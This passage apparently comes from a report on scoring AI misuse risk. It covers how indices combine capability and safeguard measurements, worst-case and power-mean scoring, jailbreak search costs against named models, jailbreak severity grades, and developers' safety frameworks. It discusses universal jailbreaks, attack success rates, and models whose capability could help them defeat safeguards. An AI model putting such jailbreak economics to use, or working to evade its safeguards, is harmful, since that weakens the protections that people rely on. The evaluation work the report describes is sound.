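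| Domain | Published rise in the index | If the index is c(1 − s) | If it is the geometric mean of c and 1 − s | If it is their arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31% | 31% | 72% | 62% |
| Biology | 38% | 38% | 90% | 76% |
| Chemistry | 17% | 17% | 37% | 34% |
| Loss of control | 50% | 50% | 125% | 100% |

The same published figure could therefore represent an increase in harm more than twice as large. The product is also a weaker guide to harm from loss of control, because a model's capability can help it defeat its safeguards.

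The choice of capability test affects a risk score as much as the formula does. Over the same year, the top score on WMDP-Cyber, which tests knowledge of cyberattacks, rose 28%, from 68.9 to 88.0, or 44% after correcting both scores for guessing. The top score on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, rose 60%, from 25 to 40. If safeguards had stayed the same, a multiplicative score would have risen by 28%, 44% or 60%, depending on which capability measure it used.

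The published rises are also rises in the highest index that any model had reached so far, which can't fall. This measure therefore doesn't show that in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, the indices of the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax model families rose early in the year and then declined, while those of the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. It is useful to readers who worry about the worst model anyone has released, particularly if its weights remain available, but a rise in it isn't evidence that the typical new model is more dangerous.

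Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that version 2.0 of the platform launched on July 19, 2026, and that risk indices rose severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Two months earlier, the newsletter had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety in loss of control stagnated.

A plain product of the 2025 test percentages could hardly produce a severalfold rise. The best scores on the three cyber tests that Concordia AI highlighted were already 88%, 92% and 40%, so even perfect scores would multiply them by only 1.1, 1.1 and 2.5. A larger rise would require either that safeguards failed more often, which doesn't fit the improvement in misuse, or that the earlier record belonged to a much less capable model. New tests, a new scale or a new formula seem more likely to explain much of the rise, at least for misuse.

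A threshold can magnify a capability gain by moving the zero point of the scale. If a builder counts only capability above 0.6, because weaker models give attackers no real help, the capability score becomes (c − 0.6)/0.4. A model that improves from 0.65 to 0.8 gains 23% on the original scale, but its new score quadruples from 0.125 to 0.5, and so does the product if safeguards are unchanged. If attackers really gain nothing from a model below 0.6, fourfold is a better estimate of the added harm than 23%. But the result depends heavily on where the builder puts the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the same improvement doubles the score.

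The test that NYU DRI applied to the HDI would show how much of the rise comes from the new formula and how much from the newer model. Suppose the old record was 0.10 under the old formula and the new record is 0.30 under the new one. Someone with the underlying measurements could rescore the old record-holder under the new formula. If it gets 0.20, the change of formula doubled the score and the newer model raised it by a further 50%. If it still gets 0.10, the whole threefold rise comes from the newer model.

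## Scores set by the weakest result

Sums and products let a good result make up for a bad one, but a minimum depends only on the worst result. If a model's safeguards score 95, 90, 90 and 40 on four tests, the minimum is 40. Raising the 40 to 50 would add 10 points to the combined score, but raising the 95 to 100 would add none. If higher numbers mean more risk, the equivalent rule is to take the maximum.

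A risk score can use the worst result across capability and safeguard measurements, across kinds of harm, or across attacks on one safeguard. The argument for using the worst result is strongest for attacks and weakest for capability and safeguards.

### Where a worst case makes sense

The meaning of a minimum of the capability and safeguard scores depends on whether higher scores indicate more risk or more safety, and neither version tracks harm from misuse well. If the builder takes the larger of c and 1 − s, a model with c = 0.9 scores 0.9 whether its safeguards stop 10% of attempts or all of them, so its developer can't lower the score by improving them. If the builder takes the smaller, a model whose safeguards fail 10% of the time scores 0.1 whether c is 0.2 or 0.9, although the model with c = 0.9 would do 4.5 times as much harm. The smaller value is close to the product when either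 factor is near 1. For model A, the smaller value is 0.1 and the product is 0.09, but for model B they are 0.5 and 0.25.

Taking the maximum across kinds of harm counts only the largest one. For the model that adds $50 million a year in expected damage from biological misuse and $30 million from cyberattacks, the maximum is $50 million, while the sum is $80 million. With four kinds of harm, the total is between one and four times the maximum, so the maximum approximates the total well if one kind accounts for most of the damage. A maximum suits a reader who wants to know whether any single kind of harm is unacceptable.

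Scoring by the weakest result requires scales on which equal scores are equally bad, and safety benchmarks rarely provide them. In the company results that Emmerson and colleagues report for the EuroSafeAI index, harmful manipulation is the lowest of the four categories for seven of nine companies. Scoring each company by its lowest category would therefore rank most of them on manipulation alone. Z.ai would overtake xAI, and Alibaba would overtake Google. That would be reasonable only if a score of 41 for manipulation were as alarming as a 41 for weapons of mass destruction, and the benchmarks don't establish that.

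Attacks on a single safeguard are different because an attacker can choose among them. If the four scores above are the percentages of attempts that a model's safeguards stop under four methods of attack, the safeguards stop an average of 79% of attempts by an attacker who picks a method at random. But an attacker who knows all four methods will use the last one and succeed 60% of the time.

Scoring by the weakest result matters because safeguards are uneven in practice. The UK AI Security Institute found that models were much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful purposes. It also found that, even within one category, some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

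The worst attack is the one that gives an attacker the most help, which may not be the one that succeeds most often. Suppose one jailbreak works 80% of the time but degrades the answers until they keep only a tenth of the model's usefulness, while another works 30% of the time and preserves nine tenths. Multiplying the success rate by the remaining usefulness gives 0.08 and 0.27, so the second is worse. Its score can then replace 1 − s in the product. With c = 0.9, the risk score is 0.9 × 0.27, or about 0.24. A builder needs some scale for rating jailbreaks to identify the worst one. Ferreira compares the Frontier Model Forum's proposed grades for jailbreaks to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws.

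The builder also has to base the worst case on attack success rates or costs instead of single outcomes. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. In Gray Swan's November contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded even against GPT-6.1 Terra, the model hardest to break. If one success reduced a safeguard score to zero, every system in both sets of tests would score zero.

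### EuroSafeAI's worst-case view

Visitors to the EuroSafeAI dashboard can switch between an average and a worst-case view. In the average, Emmerson and colleagues count all five altered versions of an item, four of them reworded and one set in a simulated deployment. In the worst-case view, each item counts at the lowest score the model got on any version. The switch lowers the scores of the 18 models by 14 to 37 points. Seven of them show the range:

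| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 | 30.8 | 29.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

The index averages the lowest scores across items, so a model that fails one more item loses only a small fraction of a point. A pure minimum over all 1,188 items would probably put every model at or near zero.

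Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash are almost level on average, but Llama falls about 14 points further than the other two when each item is scored by its weakest result, probably because its behaviour depends more on the wording of a request. A model that refuses all five versions of 72% of the items, and none of the rest, scores 72 under either method. A model that refuses 72% of the versions at random also averages 72, but it refuses all five versions of only 19% of the items (0.72⁵). Rephrasing a refused request doesn't help a user of the first model, but the second will usually answer one of the other versions.

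Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a related effect with 100 harmful prompts. They varied a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The average success rate of a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. An average of 50% can mean that the model always answers half the prompts and always refuses the others, so trying again is useless, or that it answers every prompt half the time, so anyone who keeps trying will get an answer to all of them.

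EuroSafeAI's worst-case view moves none of the 18 models by more than two places in the ranking. The choice of view matters more for comparing a model with a fixed standard, such as the dashboard's letter grades, than for judging which model is safer.

Some of the fall may come from faulty test items. A blind rater compared 96 rewritten requests with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% did in the manipulation category. If a rewrite makes a request harmless, a model may reasonably answer it and still lose points. The audit covered three kinds of rewriting. If their errors are independent, about 42% of items have at least one rewrite among the three that no longer tests the original harm. These errors can affect a minimum more than an average, because a faulty rewrite that gets the lowest score determines the item's whole score.

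A determined attacker could also find a worse result than the worst of five prepared versions produces. Measuring what an attacker could find requires searching for attacks that work.

### The price of breaking four models

FAR.AI ran such a search on four leading models, attacking them under identical conditions with several hundred thousand prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its July 2026 announcement, gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds the exact figure for the second-weakest model.

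| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models and none for the two stronger ones. The gap between Grok 4.5 and the stronger pair is at least 240-fold, but averaging over all the attacks FAR.AI tried could have made that gap look much smaller. For example, if 1% of attacks work on one model and none work on another, the models' average resistance scores are 99% and 100%, even though an attacker can break the first and may not be able to break the second.

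A search cost is more informative than a pure minimum because it also depends on how common the working attacks are. If each candidate attack costs $0.50 to test and one in 100 works, an attacker spends $50 on average to find one. If the developer blocks half of the working attacks, the cost doubles to $100. A minimum over the same attacks might not change until the developer had blocked every working one.

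The cost also depends on the searcher's expertise. FAR.AI reports that, for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. If an expert's attempts worked ten times as often, the $50 search would cost $5. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts.

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. Each defence it calls for is already used by at least one developer. According to the technical report, a model that fails the standard is guaranteed to lack state-of-the-art security, but one that meets it may still be insecure. The same asymmetry applies to any worst case found by testing, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a pass may mean that nobody has tried the right attack. FAR.AI says it tested a representative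 set of attacks and held some back.

FAR.AI applies the same reasoning to models, arguing that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the least secure models within reach. The relevant figure is the largest c(1 − s) on the market, because a model with weak safeguards but little capability gives an attacker little help. Among the four invented models, the largest value is D's 0.81, and better safeguards on A would not reduce it.

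The UK AI Security Institute gives a reason not to always set the score by the weakest result. Strong defences on the most capable models can delay when a new harmful capability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare. If the best-protected model can do something that no other model can, attackers can't get that capability from a less protected model, so the best-protected model's own safeguards determine the risk until a competitor matches it.

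### Noise, extra tests and hidden changes

A minimum of noisy measurements is too low on average, because it selects whichever result had the worst luck. Suppose a model's true score is 80 on every test, and each result has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of the results is 80 however many tests there are, but the expected minimum keeps falling:

| Number of tests | Expected lowest result |
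|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 2 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 74.2 |
| 10 | 72.3 |
| 20 | 70.7 |
| 100 | 67.5 |

If testers gave one model 10 tests and an identical model 100, the second model's score would be almost five points worse. A developer would therefore look worse for submitting to more testing.

The bias can be proportionally larger for failure rates. If ten attacks each succeed against a model 3% of the time and testers try each one 100 times, the highest measured rate averages nearly 6%. Multiplying c by that figure instead of 3% would roughly double the model's risk score.

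The most direct remedy is to repeat the worst test with fresh samples and report only the second result. The repeat will average 80 if the low score was bad luck, but will be near 60 if the model really scores 60 against that attack. More tries per test also help. Quadrupling them halves the random error, which raises the expected lowest of ten results from 72.3 to 76.2.

Added tests can also lower the minimum by revealing real weaknesses. The new minimum may be more accurate, but it is no longer comparable with the minimum for a model that faced fewer attacks, and repeating tests does not fix this. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. They liken a mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Comparing the worst result from 100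 attacks on one model with the worst from 10 on another is the same kind of mistake, and so is comparing an attacker's best result from many tries with the result of a single try. A builder who adds an attack should also run it on the older models, or compare models only on the attacks they share.

A minimum also hides changes in the other results as long as they stay above the lowest. A model whose safeguards score 95, 90, 90 and 40 gets the same overall score of 40 as one whose safeguards score 41, 41, 41 and 40, so the score would not change if a new release badly weakened three of the four safeguards. An attacker who knows the best method can break both models about equally easily, but the many attackers who don't know it would find the second far easier to break. The first model is also closer to being secure, because fixing its weakest safeguard would raise its score to 90, while the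 same fix would raise the second model's score only to 41.

### Between the average and the minimum

A builder who finds the average too forgiving and the minimum too harsh can use a power mean. For two results x and y, it is

power mean = ((xᵖ + yᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how much the lower result counts. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches −∞. The table gives the power mean for results of 90 and 10, then for nine results of 90 and one of 10. The last column gives the expected power mean for the ten noisy tests with a true score of 80.

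| Exponent | 90 and 10 | Nine 90s and one 10 | Ten noisy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 50 | 82 | 80 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 30 | 72 | 80 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 18 | 50 | 80 |
| −10 | 11 | 13 | 78 |
| No lower limit (minimum) | 10 | 10 | 72 |

The harmonic mean of 10 and 90 is 18, which is close to the lower result, and noise hardly affects it. But adding eight more results of 90 raises it to 50, although an attacker can still use the method that succeeds nine times out of ten. A developer could improve such a score by adding tests that its model passes easily. A power mean with an exponent of −10 largely prevents this and has less than a quarter of the minimum's noise bias.

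The exponents in the table suit scores where high means safe. Where high means risk, the exponent has to be above 1 to give the worst result more weight, and the power mean approaches the maximum as the exponent grows. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published indices of both kinds. In its *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025), the Human Development Index is still a geometric mean, which is a power mean with an exponent of 0. The older Human Poverty Index measured deprivation and used an exponent of 3. According to Ray, in course notes on the index, the aim was to give "additional but not overwhelming weight" to the areas of worst deprivation. For risk scores of 90 and 10, an exponent of 3 gives 71, compared with an average of 50 and a maximum of 90.

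To choose an exponent, the builder can ask experts to judge a specific case. If a model's safeguards stop 90% of attempts with one method of attack and 10% with another, what single percentage for both methods would be equally safe? An answer of 30 implies an exponent of 0 (the geometric mean), and 18 implies −1 (the harmonic mean). The builder can then check the answer against the rate at which the score trades one result for the other. At 90 and 10, a small gain on the lower result offsets an equal loss on the higher one under the arithmetic mean, a loss 9 times as large under the geometric mean, and a loss 81 times as large under the harmonic mean. Experts who answered 18 but find a rate of 81 absurd should reconsider.

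The answer can also come from an estimate of how many attackers know which method works best. If half of them know and the rest choose at random, the safeguards stop 10% of attempts by the first group and 50% by the second, or 30% overall, the same as the geometric mean. If 80% know, the overall figure is 18%, the same as the harmonic mean. These matches don't generally hold for other numbers. If the safeguards stop 90% of attempts with one method and 50% with the other, and half the attackers know which works better, the overall figure is 60%, but the geometric mean is 67%. A builder who has a usable estimate of the share of attackers who know should therefore average the two groups' results, weighted by that share, instead of using an exponent.

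With any exponent of 0 or below, a single result of zero makes the whole score zero, which is sometimes the right outcome. For example, if Artificial Analysis used a geometric mean for its Safety Index, a model that refused every request would score zero because it would answer none of the harmless ones.

A safeguard score of zero may only reflect a small sample. If an attack succeeds on all 20 tries, the measured score is 0%, but safeguards that stop 14% of attempts would produce the same result about 5% of the time. If the score against another attack is 90%, the geometric mean of the two scores is 0 using the measured 0% and 35 using 14%. A power mean with an exponent of 0.5 gives 22 and 44, so it depends less on whether one of the 20 tries happened to fail.

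## Thresholds and required safeguards

Sums, products and minimums turn two measurements into a number, but someone still has to decide what number is acceptable. A threshold rule builds that decision in. It sets a required safeguard score, r(c), for each capability score, and a model passes if

s ≥ r(c)

r(c) is constant within each capability level and rises at each threshold. The rule in the table of four invented models had a single step, with r(c) = 0 for c below 0.7 and r(c) = 0.95 for c of 0.7 or more.

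Every model in a capability level must meet the same safeguard requirement. Models with c = 0.71 and c = 0.99 both need s = 0.95, and reaching 0.999 doesn't improve the result. A good score on one measurement can't make up for a shortfall on the other, so a model with c = 0.7 and s = 0.94 fails even though its capability score is the lowest in its level.

A model can therefore fail while another passes that is riskier as measured by c(1 − s). This product is 0.042 for that failing model and 0.69 for a model with c = 0.69 and no safeguards, which passes. The rule makes sense only if models below the threshold give attackers little help, so that 0.69 greatly overstates the danger.

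### Where the requirement comes from

A builder can derive the steps from a limit on risk. If c(1 − s) must not exceed a limit T, the required safeguard score is

r(c) = 1 − T/c

With T = 0.05, the requirement rises quickly at first, from 0.5 at c = 0.1 to 0.9 at c = 0.5, and then slowly, to 0.95 at c = 1. A staircase stays within the limit if each level uses the requirement for the most capable model in it:

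| Capability level | Required safeguard score | Product for the least capable model that just passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.875 | 0.013 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.929 | 0.029 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.035 |

Models at the bottom of a level have to do better than the limit of 0.05 demands. Narrower levels reduce this excess.

The limit can also be a real-world outcome. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California law and the EU's Code of Practice, covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Suppose a developer accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident each year. If people make 1,000 attempts a year to cause one, and 1% of the attempts that get past the safeguards succeed, the safeguard failure rate can be no higher than 0.01%. To support that figure, testers would need to make about 30,000 independent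 attempts without any getting past the safeguards.

SaferAI assessed 12 companies' frameworks and seldom found an argument that risk would stay within a stated limit if a model reached a capability threshold and its safeguards met the paired requirement. The Future of Life Institute has also noted that some frameworks lack quantitative thresholds. Without a number for either the capability threshold or the safeguard requirement, outsiders can't check whether the requirement is strict enough for the capability that triggers it.

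Developers have not agreed on a baseline for measuring capability, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice an open question. If the baseline is what people could do with a search engine, a threshold stays roughly where it is as AI improves. If the baseline includes every AI model already on the market, one developer's careless release raises it for all the others, and their next models may no longer cross the threshold.

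### The developers' frameworks

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the basic structure these policies share. A company names the capabilities that could enable serious harm, tests whether a model has them, and adds safeguards if it does.

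OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

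The first Critical rating came in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for that rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI based the rating on all of this evidence, and no single test score marked the threshold.

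OpenAI began acting on the rating before it was final. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans for stronger monitoring and containment on August 18. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, confirmed the rating on September 1, and released the model two days later, with the announcement in its *Safety overview* (2026).

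Axios had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. In practice, models at that level had to meet a higher safeguard requirement, and OpenAI judged that Astra did. OpenAI has not published a number for this requirement. It decides for itself whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It does report that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate of the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of nearly five. Neither figure is the s of the whole system, which also includes classifiers, monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities.

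Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a stricter version of the rule, which committed the company to pause if it lacked the safeguards a model's capabilities required. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published risk reports. Anthropic now weighs and explains a shortfall in safeguards instead of stopping automatically. In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute told the company to reverse part of the new version.

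The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, defines Critical Capability Levels for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for models that could undermine human control. When a model reaches a level, the framework calls for security against theft of the model's weights and safeguards on its use. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below these levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the Critical Capability Level, which gave the company time to prepare.

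The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) brings the same structure into regulation. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, they define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that their model has not yet reached, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, they have to act, for example by restricting or withholding the model. But each company chooses where its tiers lie. Developers also set their own tiers in METR's (2025) template for a company framework, which is drawn mainly from the Code.

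### Yellow lines, red lines and the 45° law

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets a yellow line for each risk as an early warning and a red line where the risk becomes intolerable. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone, where routine release and monitoring are enough. In the yellow zone, developers should strengthen safeguards and control access. In the red zone, they should suspend development or release. In the notation of the threshold rule, crossing the red line puts r(c) above 1, so no safeguards can satisfy the rule.

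The laboratory found no model in a red zone. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none did for cyber offence. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. A later version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, tests five kinds of risk and separates AI that helps human attackers from AI that attacks by itself.

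The laboratory's guiding principle is what it calls the AI-45° law, which says that safety should rise in step with capability, following a 45° line on a graph of safety against capability. Taken literally as a rule for c and s, this means s ≥ c. Models A, B and C lie on the line, and D lies far below it.

This literal rule is the same as capping the additive score at 0.5, because the equal-weight mean of c and 1 − s is 0.5 + (c − s)/2. It therefore has the same weaknesses. It passes both A and B, and a stricter test that turned c into c² would lower the safeguard score A needs from 0.9 to 0.81. The law is still useful as a warning to a developer whose capability scores keep rising while its safeguard scores don't, because that warning doesn't depend on the exact angle of the line.

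### Error near the line

With a threshold, a small measurement error can lead to the wrong decision about whether a model needs safeguards. Suppose a model's true capability is 0.75, the threshold is 0.7, and the test has a standard error of 0.05. The threshold is one standard error below the true capability, so if errors are normally distributed, the model will score below 0.7 and be entirely exempt from the requirement 16% of the time.

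A safety margin reduces this risk. The builder leaves the real threshold at 0.7 but applies the stronger safeguards from a lower measured score, the trigger. The price is more false alarms for models that are really below the threshold:

| Trigger | Misses a model with true c = 0.75 | Flags a model with true c = 0.65 | Flags a model with true c = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 16% | 16% | 2% |
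| 0.65 | 2% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.62 | 0.5% | 73% | 34% |

The last row is close to a policy of adding safeguards whenever a test can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. At 95% confidence, that policy requires safeguards even when the score is up to about 1.6 standard errors below 0.7.

A margin causes more false alarms when more harmless models lie just below the threshold. If a regulator tests 10 models with c = 0.75 and 90 with c = 0.60, lowering the trigger from 0.70 to 0.65 catches on average 1.4 more dangerous models and flags 12 more harmless ones, or about nine extra false alarms for each extra catch. Keeping the trigger at 0.70 and halving the standard error to 0.025 cuts misses from 16% to 2% and also reduces false alarms, but it takes about four times as many test tasks.

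More testing doesn't help if the test is biased. Poor scaffolding could lower the average score of a model with c = 0.75 to 0.65, about the size of the effect in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. Testers would then miss that the model is above the 0.7 threshold 84% of the time. Developers can also misuse repeated tests. A developer who tests the model three times and reports only the lowest result has a 40% chance of reporting a score below 0.7, even with no bias. Reporting the highest result instead reduces that chance to 0.4%.

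The same problem affects the safeguard requirement. Suppose the safeguards may fail on at most 5% of attempts, and testers make 100 attempts and allow five failures. Safeguards that really fail 6% of the time pass this test 44% of the time. Allowing only one failure cuts that to 1.5%, but safeguards that fail 2% of the time, well within the requirement, would then fail the test 60% of the time.

Developers also build margins into the safeguards, and users notice those more. In July 2026 Anthropic said that the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests on Claude Fable 5 use a larger safety margin than those on earlier models. They block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because that model is better at hacking, though Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

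Because harmful requests are rare, blocking slightly more of them can also block a lot of legitimate work. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of them and 1% of the rest. Making the classifier stricter, so that it blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the others, stops 40 more harmful requests and about 40,000 more harmless ones. That may be worth it if one harmful answer could help someone shut down a power grid. It is harder to defend if an attacker can get the same answer elsewhere.

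### Tables of ordered levels

When both measurements come as levels such as low, medium and high, people often combine them in a table called a risk matrix. Each cell shows a rating, usually a colour, for one pair of levels. Sorting models into levels discards information, and the resulting ranking of models can be badly wrong, even though the table needs only the order of the levels and so seems to avoid the problems of multiplying ranks.

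Louis Anthony Cox analysed these errors in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks, and that it can rate a smaller risk as worse than a larger one. He also found that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when one input tends to be low when the other is high.

A simple two-by-two table is enough to produce this result. Call c and 1 − s high if they are at least 0.5. Rate a model high-risk if both are high, medium if one is and low if neither is. For three models whose values of c and 1 − s add up to 0.75, the ratings are:

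| Model | c | 1 − s | Rating | c(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.09 |
| G | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.14 |
| H | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

G has the lowest rating and the highest risk. Along this line, every model with a low rating is riskier than every model with a medium one. AI developers are likely to produce this pattern, because a threshold rule requires them to strengthen safeguards as capability rises. A coarse matrix therefore ranks models less reliably the more closely their developers follow such a rule.

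Cox also worked out how to colour a matrix so that every red risk is larger than every green one. A middle colour must separate red cells from green cells, because risks on either side of a shared edge can be almost identical. A pass-or-fail rule has no middle colour, so a rule with rectangular steps will always fail some models that are less risky than others it passes. The rule's designer can only choose where those errors occur, ideally among models with similar risks.

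### Grading the severity of jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum's severity scale for jailbreaks, which Ferreira reported in November 2026, would let a builder base safeguard requirements on the severity of a failure. An earlier draft from Anthropic and the partners that use its models to secure software shows how such a scale can combine several ordered grades.

The draft rates jailbreaks for cyberattacks from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Assessors score four things:

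- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how easily someone who knows it can turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The draft adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding is appropriate for ranks like these because they work like logarithms. However, it assumes that one step is worth about the same on all four scores, and the draft offers no evidence of this.

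Two exceptions limit how much one score can make up for another. If the jailbreak gives an attacker no new capability, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Without this rule, a useless jailbreak could score points for being public and easy to use. If all four scores ran from 0 to 4, a useless jailbreak that scored 0, 4, 4 and 4 would total 12, the same as one that gave experts major help and scored 4, 3, 3 and 2.

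The other exception is that assessors may raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable technique exposed one critical flaw in widely used software. This rule lets assessors correct the result when the formula understates a rare but severe case, and it prevents developers from persuading them to lower an embarrassing rating. It also pushes average ratings up, so a rise in average severity could partly reflect assessors using this discretion more often.

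Anthropic illustrates the baseline problem with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, even though the model's behaviour is identical, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

A builder can use the scale to set a safeguard requirement without a percentage, for example, that testers know of no critical jailbreak. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Such a requirement is easy to understand, but less testing makes it easier to meet, so it should also specify how much testing is needed.

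### Vetoes and outranking

Threshold rules sort models into those that pass and those that fail, but some readers also want a ranking. Outranking methods can rank models without letting a large advantage on one measurement offset a disadvantage on another. They compare models in pairs and record which is worse on each measurement, ignoring the size of the difference.

Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo set out a method for ranking countries in a 2009 article, *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries*. Each measurement has a weight. For every pair of countries, the method adds up the weights of the measurements that favour each country, and splits a measurement's weight equally if the two tie on it. It then considers every possible ranking and picks the one with the most total support across all pairs. Because the method ignores how far apart two countries' scores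 are, its weights express importance, which they don't in a weighted sum.

The method is too crude to be useful with only c and 1 − s. A has higher capability than B but better safeguards, so whichever measurement has more weight decides which ranks as riskier. If capability has 51% of the weight, the order from most to least risky is D, A, B, C. If safeguards have 51%, it is D, C, B, A. At equal weights, A, B and C tie.

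More measurements make the method more informative, but ignoring distances can still produce a dangerous answer. Suppose biological capability and biological safeguards have weights of 30% each, and their cyber equivalents 20% each:

| Measurement | Weight | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological capability | 30% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Biological safeguard failure | 30% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Cyber capability | 20% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
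| Cyber safeguard failure | 20% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

L is slightly safer than K on three measurements, which together carry 70% of the weight. But L's biological safeguards fail eight times as often as K's, and its product for biology is 0.44, compared with 0.06 for K.

A veto prevents this. In the ELECTRE methods, which Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, one option can't outrank another if it is worse on any single measurement by more than a set amount. If the veto is set at a difference of 0.5 in safeguard failure, L can't rank as safer than K, whatever their other measurements are. K doesn't automatically rank as safer than L either, since only 30% of the weight supports it. The method may leave the two unranked, which is awkward for a public league table but accurately reflects how little the rule can settle. A veto also makes the size of differences matter again, so the builder has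 to be able to defend what a gap of 0.5 means.

Pairwise majorities can also form a cycle. If three equally weighted measurements rank three models as PQR, QRP and RPQ, then P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by two to one. Munda and Nardo's method picks the ranking with the most support, but here three rankings tie. Adding a model can also change the order of the existing ones. For a handful of models, thresholds on the few most important measurements are easier to explain, and they leave the models that pass unranked.

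### Jumps, moved lines and trends

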